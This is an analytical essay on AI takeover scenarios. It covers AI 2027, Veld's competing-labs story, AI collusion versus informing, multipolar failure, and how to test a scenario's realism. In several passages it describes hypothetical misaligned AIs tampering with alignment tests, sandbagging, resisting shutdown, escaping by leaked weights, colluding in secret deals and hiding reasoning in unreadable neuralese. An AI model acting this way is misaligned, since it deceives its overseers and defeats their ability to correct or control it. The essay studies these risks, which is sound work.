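Scott Alexander's *Tales of Takeover in CCF-World* (2023), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten that draws on conversations with Kokotajlo, assumes that AI improves quickly but without sudden jumps. In its scenario, perhaps three to ten companies train large models, and customers adapt them to different jobs. If customers do this mainly by giving the models instructions, the models' deepest values still come from their original training. The natural factions would then be all the copies of OpenAI's model, all the copies of Anthropic's model and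 so on, and each faction might behave more like an ant colony than like a million individuals.

But AIs with identical weights may still have conflicting aims. Two copies of a person who wanted to save the rainforest would be allies, while two copies of a person who wanted to be the richest in town would be rivals. Copies of an AI that wanted the world to contain more factories could likewise work together. Copies could not rely on each other if each wanted a high score on its own task, or if their misalignment was bounded in Barak's sense.

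Companies may also retrain copies for particular jobs, which could change their values. Alexander suggests that if the AI running missile defence had different values from those running factories and traffic, the factions would be smaller and humans would have a better chance of bargaining with them. Kokotajlo thought deliberately promoting such variety might help a little, but that too many things could go wrong.

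Even copies with the same aim would have different information. One might notice a weakness in a power company's security while the others were writing code. A copy that received a message calling for a revolt would have to work out whether it came from another copy or from developers running a test. Having many copies also makes secrecy harder. If each of 300,000 copies had a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing the plan, the chance that none of them did would be about 5 percent. That calculation assumes the copies act independently, but identical copies might all keep quiet for the same reason.

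Copies can also fail together without any plan. According to the Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness*, one unusual input can lead every agent built on the same model to the same wrong answer. To a human supervisor, this looks as if several agents had checked the work and agreed. Such a failure in a power grid would be an accident rather than a takeover, but people who relied on one copy to check another would have much less protection than they thought.

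### How close the laboratories are in late 2026

A small lead can become a large one once AI speeds up research. The leader might also take its rivals' customers, or a government might merge the companies. But this argument holds only if one company is clearly ahead when the acceleration begins and can keep its discoveries from leaking or being copied.

Late in 2026, three American companies were close together. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. The November figures in this table come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and from its page on Anthropic's leading model, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*:

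| Developer | Best score on 27 October | Best score in mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | About 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | 50 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

In November Google was five points behind Anthropic, but Google's best score had risen by ten points in three weeks. Index points don't convert exactly into months, but gaps this small suggest that the leader was only weeks or a few months ahead.

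The ranking of models also depends on the test. In October, six models each led at least one of the nine tests in the index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark covering 11 fields, including chip design and cybersecurity, although the model did badly at software engineering. Astra also scored 79 on Artificial Analysis' early test of planning and acting in the physical world, against 75 for Fable 5.2. The best AI at research might therefore not be the best at running factories.

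Neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra was ready to replace a workforce. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the two models topped Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, but neither met the institute's standard for employees when Epoch tried them on its own work.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were much further behind. The best ones available in October scored 32, which was 26 points below the leader and also below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. A stronger one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, but its developer hadn't yet released the weights. The gap between Kimi and the leader was 12 points, compared with 3 on the previous version of the index, but Artificial Analysis had changed several of the tests, so open-weight models may not have fallen further behind. Still, people who wanted to run their own AI for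 protection would have had a considerably weaker one.

These scores cover models that customers can use. A company might keep a much stronger one for its own research, as OpenBrain does. The scores also date from a time when progress at Anthropic had perhaps doubled in speed, and companies that are level at that pace could develop a wide gap if progress ran at 50 times its original speed. The evidence contradicts the idea that one company already has a commanding lead, but it doesn't rule out a company gaining one later.

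### Veld's scenario: three companies a month apart

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, January 2026) makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down.

Competition leads the companies to release their models early. A NeuroMorph model makes a hospital's software faster by removing a safety check that rarely mattered, and four patients die. The public is furious, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 percent. Elaris builds on NeuroMorph's safety research and produces Elara-3, which is mostly aligned.

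In one scenario, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover that it is misaligned, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. At DeepCent, the copy allies with Deep-1, another misaligned AI. The two don't trust each other, so they combine their copies into a single organisation in which each depends on the other.

Meanwhile, the American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other's alignment. Agent-4 tampers with the evidence, and the results are ambiguous, but the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. By then it has escaped. It publishes its own weights and offers its help to governments that fear American dominance. The United States offers these governments access to Elara-3 if they let inspectors into their data centres. More than a dozen countries refuse and start using Agent-4, which gains access to their weapons.

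Agent-4 and Deep-2, the improved version of Deep-1, still think they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over, and delay favors Elara-3. After failing to provoke a world war, they offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 gets half of outer space and Agent-4 gets a quarter. Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies, and humans keep Earth. Most governments think they are signing an arms-control treaty, but Consensus-1, the new AI that enforces it, also enforces the secret division of space. Elara-3 later helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, whose AI advisers had betrayed them.

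Humans survive in the scenario because one of the three competing companies built an aligned AI. If all three had failed to build one, nobody would have bargained on humanity's behalf. Veld acknowledges that he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project.

Elara-3 also gets poor terms. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war against it, yet they receive three-quarters of space. Elara-3 accepts this because it wants to avoid deaths and prefers a small, certain share to a gamble, while its opponents care little about casualties and are willing to risk everything. A well-aligned AI could be at a disadvantage in any negotiation of this kind, because its opponents can threaten the people it cares about.

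Kokotajlo found the story slightly too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar events often happened in his team's simulation exercises. He also conceded that Agent-4 gives up too easily in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Veld thinks it is just as plausible that the treaty collapses and a world war follows. He chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out.

### Whether rival AIs would side with each other

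AIs with different aims would have a reason to avoid fighting. Suppose two equally strong AIs could fight over 100 units of resources, and the war would destroy 40 of those units. Each would end up with 30 on average, so both would prefer to split the resources peacefully and get 50 each. They would have no reason to give humans a share unless humans could also do serious damage or one of the AIs cared about them.

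However, each AI could also gain by telling humans about the other. The researchers Lukas Finnveden and Tom Davidson debated this in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). Finnveden expects several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate to overthrow humanity and then divide the spoils. Davidson asks why none of them would make a deal with a group of humans instead, since one informer could expose all the others.

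A rough calculation helps to identify what the choice depends on. Suppose two AIs are considering a joint takeover that has a 60 percent chance of success, after which they would split 100 units equally. Joining is then worth 30 units to each, provided the other joins too. Humans promise 20 units to an AI that reports the plot, but it thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that they will pay, so reporting is worth 10. The numbers in this table are illustrative:

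| Situation | Value of joining | Value of reporting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 30 | 10 | Join |
| Humans are 90 percent likely to pay | 30 | 18 | Join |
| The plot has a 25 percent chance of success | 12.5 | 10 | Join |
| Both changes together | 12.5 | 18 | Report |
| Five AIs share the spoils, and humans are 90 percent likely to pay | 12 | 18 | Report |

An AI that expects another to report their plot to humans should report it first, because joining a plot that humans already know about gains it nothing. Mutual suspicion could therefore break up an alliance that would benefit all its members. Having more competing AIs helps humans, because each one's share of the gains is smaller and there are more potential informers.

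How much the AIs want also matters. An AI with no use for more than 20 units would gain nothing from a larger share, so it would report the plot whenever it considered the humans' promise more reliable than the plot. Davidson makes a similar point and adds that a few people could pay such an AI without all of humanity agreeing. Finnveden is pessimistic mainly about AIs that want as much as they can get.

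The two also disagree about whose promises are more credible. Davidson thinks humans have an advantage because they can make legal commitments, while AIs that plan to lie and break the law have little reason to trust each other. He compares them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after they win. Finnveden replies that the AIs would make sure each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, rather than rely on promises. Agent-4 and Deep-1 do something similar when they make themselves dependent on each other.

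If two superintelligent systems accused each other, humans might also be unable to tell which was honest, because they couldn't follow the technical evidence, as in Veld's alignment tests. Davidson thinks some evidence would still be clear, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of its data centre. He concedes that capable AIs would eventually become good at making deals, and that humans might not offer good ones.

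Alexander describes how to prepare such an offer in advance, which he calls a model amnesty. A government or an AI company would reward any misaligned AI that turned itself in, perhaps with its own data centre and free electricity. Researchers could then study what went wrong in its training and withdraw other copies of the same model. An AI that could take over alone would have no reason to accept, but one that could at best join a faction might accept. Kokotajlo worried mainly that humans would break their promise, because AIs have no legal rights and a frightened public might demand that the government shut down the AI that turned itself in.

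An alliance of AIs against humans is therefore plausible but far from certain. It becomes much more likely if the AIs can communicate secretly and humans have made no offer that an AI could trust.

### How many AIs could displace humans without a conspiracy

Rival AIs might not have to agree on anything to take control. Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a world where many separate systems have come to seek influence. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts society, and a few automated systems fail. Their failures then cause others to fail.

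At some point, the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from grabbing power during the disorder than from continuing to behave. Each can work this out without coordinating with the others. Christiano calls this a *correlated automation failure*. Preventing minor accidents could make such a failure harder to foresee, because people might never see a medium-sized failure that would alarm them. He also describes a quieter version in which military leaders give an order one day and find that nothing happens.

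Critch goes further and makes competition the cause. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario called the production web, which begins with software that helps managers run their companies. The software is so good that it soon replaces the managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and utilities trade more and more with each other, because they negotiate faster than companies run by people. Together with robot manufacturers, they eventually supply each other with everything they need.

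Each company aims, roughly, to maximise production. People get cheap goods and former employees get generous retirement packages, so nobody can easily prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, all of which people need and machines don't.

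Critch tells three versions of the story, and humans lose in all of them. AI replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and in the third the banks automate instead of being bypassed. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Correcting or shutting down one company's AI would make little difference, because a competitor would take its place. Critch wants to make individual systems safer and also to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

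Competition alone doesn't fully explain why everyone dies. An automated company that faithfully served its shareholders could be as efficient as the others and still pay them its profits, and the shareholders would presumably spend some of that money on keeping the air breathable. For everyone to die, companies must also stop serving their owners, and governments must fail to protect shared resources. Critch explains the first failure by making the companies' real goals an unintended product of their training. His third version explains the second, since countries with strict rules have to relax them or lose business to countries with loose ones.

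The production web takes much longer than a coup, so people have more time to respond. It resembles gradual disempowerment, except that it ends in human extinction.

### Buterin's objection that everyone else stands still

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a critique of *AI 2027* in July 2025. He doubts that AI will progress as fast as it does in the scenario, but sets that aside. He mainly objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same, even though the scenario also has AI curing cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install air filters and sensors in people's buildings.

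He applies this to each of the AI's methods. He estimates that in a biological attack, cleaner air could reduce the spread of disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people could reduce it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system could reduce it by another factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. Developers could counter hacking by using AI to find the flaws in their software before releasing it. People could guard against manipulation by having their own AI analyse what the more powerful one tells them, and politicians and officials would need this help most.

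Buterin thinks these defences might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position, even without guaranteeing victory, if they created a good chance that its attack would partly fail. He therefore considers it dangerous to build one dominant AI and hope that it is aligned, because nobody would be left to resist if it wasn't.

Kokotajlo agrees that relying on one dominant AI is dangerous, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*. But he replies that by 2028 in the scenario, there is no independent second-strongest AI to build the defences. The leading companies have absorbed or defeated their competitors, and both the American and the Chinese systems are misaligned. These systems could fund many impressive safety projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. Even good defences might not be enough, because a country such as France could protect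 its power grid from hackers and still lose to an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during the acceleration. At least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to delay that company by more than three months. He thinks a six-month gap would probably be too large. Davidson disagrees. He argues that factories and weapons take years to build, so a defender six months behind could still respond in time. His argument is strong for a takeover that depends on a robot economy, but weaker for one like Sable's, which relies on secrecy at first.

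The scores from late 2026 support Buterin more than Kokotajlo on how close the companies are, but they don't show whether any of the companies will have an aligned AI when it matters. If each of three companies independently had a 30 percent chance of aligning its AI, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 66 percent. If they all used the same methods, that chance might stay close to 30 percent. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski argues that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs on similar data in similar ways.

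Someone would also have to build the defences in time. Yudkowsky points out in the same discussion that before chatbots began to bring on psychosis, nobody had prepared an AI to help the people affected. Buterin presents his proposals as things people should start working on, and his case is stronger if superintelligence takes longer to arrive.

### Whether competition protects humans

Alexander compares humans among powerful AIs to Native Americans among European settlers. He gives three reasons why Native Americans still have some land and rights after losing their wars. Enough settlers objected to killing them all, the remaining land was not worth a final war, and today other minorities defend Native American rights because their own could be next.

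Humans can't count on any of these. Misaligned AIs might have no moral objections, and humans' ability to do damage would shrink as the AIs grew stronger. Some AI factions might support human rights to protect their own, but they could also agree on rules that covered every AI and no humans. Kokotajlo saw only about a 5 percent chance of a future in which misaligned AIs with different values preserved something like today's laws and economy, with humans as a poor but protected minority.

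The comparison also explains why humans might keep giving AIs more power. A Native leader who was losing a civil war could offer the British land in return for military help, and the leader's opponents would then turn to the French. People could see that the Europeans were taking control, but any group that stopped seeking their help first risked losing to its rivals. Similarly, the United States and China could each give AI more authority to avoid losing to the other, and postpone the question of whether it was aligned.

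Economic competition could make workers worse off by lowering the price of robots, which limits how much employers will pay people. Human wages could be higher if a single company charged high prices for its robots, but that company would also have far more political power.

Competition protects humans better against a secret takeover than against being replaced in the open. Rival AIs could expose a plot, and having several companies makes it more likely that at least one AI is aligned, unless they all make the same mistakes. These safeguards don't help much if the companies are competing to replace people and their customers are happy with the results. Competitors would have to accept common limits to prevent that.

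## How to test whether such a scenario is realistic

A takeover scenario can be believable at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. To judge how realistic it is, a reader has to combine the probabilities of its steps and consider other ways the same outcome could happen.

### How the chances of the steps combine

Suppose a scenario has seven steps, each with a 70 percent chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all seven happen is

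0.7^7 ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent. Someone who found every step fairly likely would have to call the whole story unlikely.

The steps in a scenario usually affect each other. A government that lets an AI run its ministries is more likely to let it run factories too. If the first of seven steps has a 70 percent chance, and each later one has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 37 percent chance. An early step can also make later ones less likely, for instance if it causes an accident that frightens people into resisting the next step.

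Other routes to the same ending raise its probability. If three unrelated stories each had an 8 percent chance and all ended in a takeover, the chance of at least one happening would be about 22 percent. Steps within a single story may also have substitutes. For example, an AI that fails to persuade a ministry might still buy a company. If each of the seven steps had a backup with its own 70 percent chance, each step would succeed 91 percent of the time, and the whole story would have about a 52 percent chance.

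Few people do this arithmetic when they read a story. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent of people chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

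Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group gave an average probability of 0.14 percent that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave 0.47 percent for such a suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The invasion made a suspension easier to imagine, but the second estimate should have been no higher than the first, because it excluded suspensions that happened for any other reason.

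The leaked memo and the 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* may have a similar effect. They make the story easier to picture, but the story with these details can't be more likely than the simpler claim that a company keeps using an AI it has reason to distrust.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a well-known attempt to put a number on each link. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) is about AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own strategic position. Carlsmith estimated the chance of each premise by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

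| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause enormous damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
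| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5 percent. A version with only three premises gave about the same answer, so the number of premises wasn't responsible for the result. But Carlsmith considered the estimate very unstable. When he tried low-end and high-end probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1 to 40 percent.

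A year after the first draft, he raised his total to over 10 percent, according to the summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. Raising the probability of the third premise from 40 to 60 percent and the fifth from 40 to 55 percent would be enough to double the result.

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, later worked through the same premises and arrived at an overall probability of 1 percent. They gave the last three premises 25, 5 and 40 percent. They disagreed most with Carlsmith about the fifth premise, whether AI systems that had already done enormous damage would go on to disempower everyone. Separate estimates help locate such disagreements, even if nobody trusts the total. The superforecasters' numbers are also inconsistent, because even if the first three premises were certain, the last three multiply to 0.5 percent, half the overall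 figure.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland, who later helped write *AI 2027*, objected to multiplying the probabilities of the steps to a catastrophe because he thought it biases people towards low estimates. He preferred to ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely. For example, if safety required five things to go right and each had an 80 percent chance, the chance of failure would be about 67 percent. The estimate can therefore depend on whether the steps being multiplied lead to disaster or to safety.

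People who split a claim into many stages may also give each stage too low a probability, because they don't fully imagine that the earlier stages have happened. Carlsmith discussed this problem in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, but pointed out that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. Another commenter objected that an estimate of 5 percent means 95 percent confidence that no such catastrophe will happen.

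Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, think such calculations make speculation seem objective and precise. That is a good reason to publish the range along with the total. But leaving out the numbers wouldn't remove the uncertainty, and it would make it harder to see which premise a critic rejects.

### Five questions for a scenario

Before putting a probability on a step, a reader needs to know whether the step would work at all. These questions help:

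- Which ability does the step need, and has anyone demonstrated it or does the writer assume it?
- Do the physical quantities and delays add up?
- What does each government, company and rival AI want at that moment?
- Where could people still stop the process, and why don't they?
- Which observation would show that the scenario is failing?

A scenario may be realistic even if it relies on abilities AI doesn't have yet, but a measured trend is better evidence for such an ability than a predicted date for a breakthrough. *AI 2027* bases its coding forecast partly on the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete, which had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The story also relies on a breakthrough called *neuralese*, in which a model passes long lists of numbers back to itself instead of writing its thoughts down. Neuralese might carry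 over a thousand times as much information as a word or word fragment, which carries about 17 bits, but people can't read it. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected it to become worthwhile by April 2027, but when they wrote the story they knew of no leading company that used it.

Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating anything that hasn't happened as impossible. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) rejects *AI 2027* largely because nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in AI by November 2025. He also cites the fall in yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. Within a year, METR tentatively attributed most of a large speed-up at Anthropic to AI assistance.

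**Quantities and delays.** Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the 81 papers discussed the material, economic or political conditions that AI development depends on. *AI 2027* does much better. For example, it estimates AI's electricity use and puts OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 at 20 percent and China's at 10 percent.

A realistic scenario needs plausible assumptions as well as correct arithmetic. The hypothetical algae in *AI 2027* double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months. Starting from a single cell that covers ten square micrometres, this would take about 85 doublings, or six weeks, which fits within the two months. But the calculation doesn't establish whether algae could double that fast or where they would get their nutrients.

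Weapons are a harder test. In 2028, Agent-5 promises that within a few months it can give the American military weapons that resist anything China can produce. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production. A superintelligence could greatly shorten the design work, but engineers would still have to build prototypes, test them and fix whatever failed.

**Motives.** Carlsmith worries more about an AI system that does excellent work than about one that is obviously useless or disobedient, which he doesn't expect companies to deliberately deploy. He compares the capable system to a species of genetically engineered chimpanzee, much cleverer than humans, that works in a laboratory for food and entertainment. If the chimpanzees could design a vaccine during a pandemic or win an election for a senator, somebody would use them despite the danger, and anyone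 who refused would lose to competitors who used them.

But competition doesn't always make companies reckless. Carlsmith points out that drug companies also gain by being first, yet regulation, legal liability and market pressure have kept their safety standards fairly high. A writer whose scenario relies on competition therefore has to explain why similar restraints would fail for AI.

One way to test a scenario is to look at the chances people have to stop the AI and why they don't take them. In *AI 2027*, officials and OpenBrain agree in August 2027 to set up an emergency shutdown system for data centres. A month later, Agent-3, an older AI that tests Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment research, which suggests they had been using part of their ability to do it badly. Nobody shuts Agent-4 down, because each strange result could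 have an innocent explanation and the tools for detecting deceptive thoughts also give false alarms.

The British government can't help either. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with British evaluators before deploying them, but it counts only public release as deployment and uses its best models only internally. This gap is realistic, and governments could close it with agreements that cover internal use.

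Kokotajlo and colleagues name one sign that would count against their scenario. If the AI systems that automate AI research still reason mostly in honest, readable English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and they write that their story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic". The later steps are harder to check because a patient hostile AI would behave like a friendly one for years.

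### The questions applied to *AI 2027*

This table applies the question that is hardest to answer to each main step of the race ending:

| Step | Main problem | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research during 2027 | Ability: progress in 2025 was about two-thirds as fast as in the story, though it sped up in 2026 | Plausible, perhaps somewhat later |
| Agent-4 hides hostile aims during testing | Ability: today's models deceive people to finish tasks, but nobody has clearly caught one following a long-term plan of its own | Possible, but assumed |
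| The committee keeps using Agent-4 | Chances to stop: a clear test result could change the vote | Plausible while the evidence is ambiguous |
| Officials and generals rely on Agent-5 within months | Delays: the story itself describes slow military procurement a year earlier | Plausible for a few offices, too fast for whole governments |
| Factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028 | Quantities: scarce parts and construction times would hold back humanoids | Too fast without superhuman engineering |
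| The American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal | Motives: either could gain by exposing the other, and weaker rivals do little | Possible, but needs more explanation |
| Robot industry fills the zones and much of the ocean by early 2030 | Ability: this needs machines that nobody knows how to build | Speculative |
| Consensus-1 kills everyone | Signs of failure: years of good behaviour would not rule it out | Possible if the earlier steps happen, but less certain than loss of control |

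The early steps are the most realistic, and the industrial ones are the least. If the robots arrived five years late, the takeover could still happen, but people would have more elections, more accidents to learn from and more time to notice the deal between the AIs. A delay therefore changes the chances of the other steps as well as the date of the takeover.

### How the authors made *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and asking what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and added the slowdown ending later to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

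They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems and respond to each other's moves. More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts on AI governance and technical AI work.

An exercise like this is good for exposing a plan that works only if nobody else reacts to it. For example, the person playing China has a reason to look for a way around a treaty that the American player considers settled. Players may also come up with moves that are missing from the original scenario.

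The exercises can't show how likely a takeover is. If the AI won 15 of 25 games, that wouldn't mean the real probability was 60 percent, because all the games would share the same basic rules and many of the organisers' assumptions. The outcome also depends heavily on the setup. The humans won easily in a later version where a cautious and competent American government led an international pause, but the AIs won easily in another where China was the cautious and competent country.

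The referee also has to decide within minutes whether an unusual plan would work, and nobody at the table can play a superintelligence convincingly. Expert comments help correct mistakes, but a hundred reviewers are less informative if most already share the authors' view of AI.

Kokotajlo's record is a better reason to take the early part of the story seriously. In 2021 he wrote a less detailed scenario that got many things wrong but correctly predicted American limits on chip exports to China, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step. These developments all took place over a few years, so they are much weaker evidence about how a superintelligence would behave or how quickly it could build factories.

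### Marcus's long shots

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI forecasts, calls the story "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025). He complains that Kokotajlo and colleagues give no probability for the critical steps and do not seriously analyze other possible futures. He also thinks they never really explain how each agent leads to the next, and that the lively political scenes distract readers from the lack of engineering detail.

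To show how unlikely the story is, Marcus imagines eight critical conditions, each with a 5 percent chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of all eight is

0.05^8 ≈ 0.00000000004

or about one in 26 billion. He considers even 5 percent generous.

This calculation's result depends mostly on the assumption that the conditions are independent. But an AI that could do all of a company's coding would make a superhuman AI researcher much more likely, and a superhuman researcher would make superintelligence more likely. If the first condition still has a 5 percent chance, but each of the other seven has a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones have been met, the chance of meeting all eight is about one in 700. That is roughly 36 million times Marcus's figure.

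The calculation also covers only the story exactly as written. Marcus himself says that a late step would push back the rest of the timetable, and a takeover in 2036 would be no better than one in 2030. His objection is strongest against anyone who treats the dates as a firm prediction. The number is far too low as an estimate of the chance of any AI takeover, because it leaves out delays and every other route to a takeover.

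He is right that *AI 2027* has no estimate for the whole chain. It gives probability distributions for when AI will reach certain abilities, but no comparable figures for the secret deal or the final attack. It was published with only two endings, which share the same first two and a half years. Its authors offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and the AI Futures Project has since published several of its own, including one in which the chief executive of an AI company quietly takes over the world.

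Other organisations start with a range of futures. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in 2026 by GO-Science, the British government's science office, builds five scenarios from six major uncertainties. CFG's set ranges from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. Such sets help people avoid fixating on one future, but each scenario is less detailed, so readers have fewer steps to challenge.

Marcus also says *AI 2027* never considers working with China, but in the story China offers a treaty and most Americans want to negotiate, though the President refuses. His other concern is that frightening stories help AI companies raise money and encourage American and Chinese hawks to race faster. That may be true, but even an accurate forecast could have those effects, so it isn't evidence that the story is unrealistic.

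### Two targets

Some sceptics argue that a takeover requires developers to accidentally build an AI that both wants to take over the world and is capable of doing it. A great many possible minds, including every human mind, lack that capability.

Believers in AI doom often argue that most goals an AI could have would conflict with human survival. Sceptics reply that developers test systems, discard those that behave badly and use the results to correct the next attempt, so they aren't picking an AI at random from all the possible ones.

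An AI that wanted to take over but wasn't capable enough might try anyway and fail. After such a warning shot, governments would tighten security and more researchers would work on alignment, so the next hostile AI would face a harder task. Competition could make early attempts more likely, because an AI that expected to be replaced soon by a stronger rival with different goals might act while it still could.

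This argument depends on AI systems making mistakes that people can see. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 avoids a warning shot by waiting, and its developers' tests reward it for appearing safe. People would also have to react to the warnings they got, but in the scenario the committee votes to continue even after the memo about Agent-4 reaches the front pages. And surviving one weak AI doesn't rule out a later takeover, because companies will go on to build stronger ones.

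The sceptics have a good case against scenarios in which the first dangerous AI succeeds at its first attempt. Their case is weaker against scenarios in which AI gains power legally for years before doing anything hostile, because people would by then have given it much of the capability it needed.

### Many causes at once

Barak doubts that a disaster would have one main cause. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* he finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the story of Sable, because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability and takes place in believable companies and government offices. But he now thinks such a takeover is less likely than he once did, and he expects warning signs if the world is heading towards one.

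Barak's best guess is that if advanced AI turns out very badly, the result will be a "hot mess", in which several problems, each survivable on its own, make each other worse. He compares this to the First World War, which grew into a four-year global conflict that none of the countries involved had intended.

In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and after terrorists use AI in a serious attack, the American government restricts new models to AI laboratories and national security. Rumours spread about what these secret systems can do. China stops releasing its models openly and begins its own secret project. Eventually one side believes its AI and robots have given it a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

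This scenario does not require a misaligned superintelligence, although misaligned models help start the rumours by acting outside the laboratory without permission. A safeguard against one danger can increase another. For example, restricting access to the best models might keep them away from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power.

Barak offers the example only as a rough outline. It has about as many steps as *AI 2027*, so the same arithmetic applies. The general category is much more likely than the example because it includes so many combinations. That breadth also makes it hard to test, since almost any bad outcome with several causes would count as a hot mess and few observations could disprove the idea. The category is most useful as a reminder to check whether several smaller problems are getting worse at the same time.

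### The case for being concrete

Kokotajlo and colleagues knew that their story would almost certainly not come true in every detail. They compare it to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are worth running even though no real war would follow the script. Writing out the full story made them notice questions they had missed, and its specific predictions let others check later who was right. Critics can also dispute a detailed scenario much more easily than an abstract warning that a superintelligence "would find a way".

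In October 2025, Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo extended this argument to policy in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. They want anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the plan makes things better. The writer should ask at each point what happens next and whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning nobody has an obvious way to do better by acting differently.

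Turner and Kokotajlo apply this test to a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In the world of *AI 2027*, the law might have prevented some careless product releases early on, but OpenBrain would still have had to choose between keeping Agent-4 and losing the race. Turner and Kokotajlo accept that the law could still help with other dangers.

The method also exposed a gap in one of their plans. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

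A plan that fails this test has a serious problem, but passing it proves little, because a writer can usually find some future in which a favourite policy works. Turner and Kokotajlo also warn that people overestimate the likelihood of events they have imagined in detail, so writing a scenario can make its author overconfident. They recommend using outside reviewers and choosing policies that would work in several futures.

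One reader objected that leaders often act out of pride or on a whim, and gave American tariffs and export controls as examples. A story in which every government calmly pursues its interests could therefore be less realistic than one in which a president reacts to an insult. The AI Futures Project allows for actors who are ignorant or fail to coordinate, but asks the writer to state the reason. A critic can examine a claim such as "The President refuses the treaty because his advisers expect to win", whereas a refusal with no stated reason may be there only to move the plot along.
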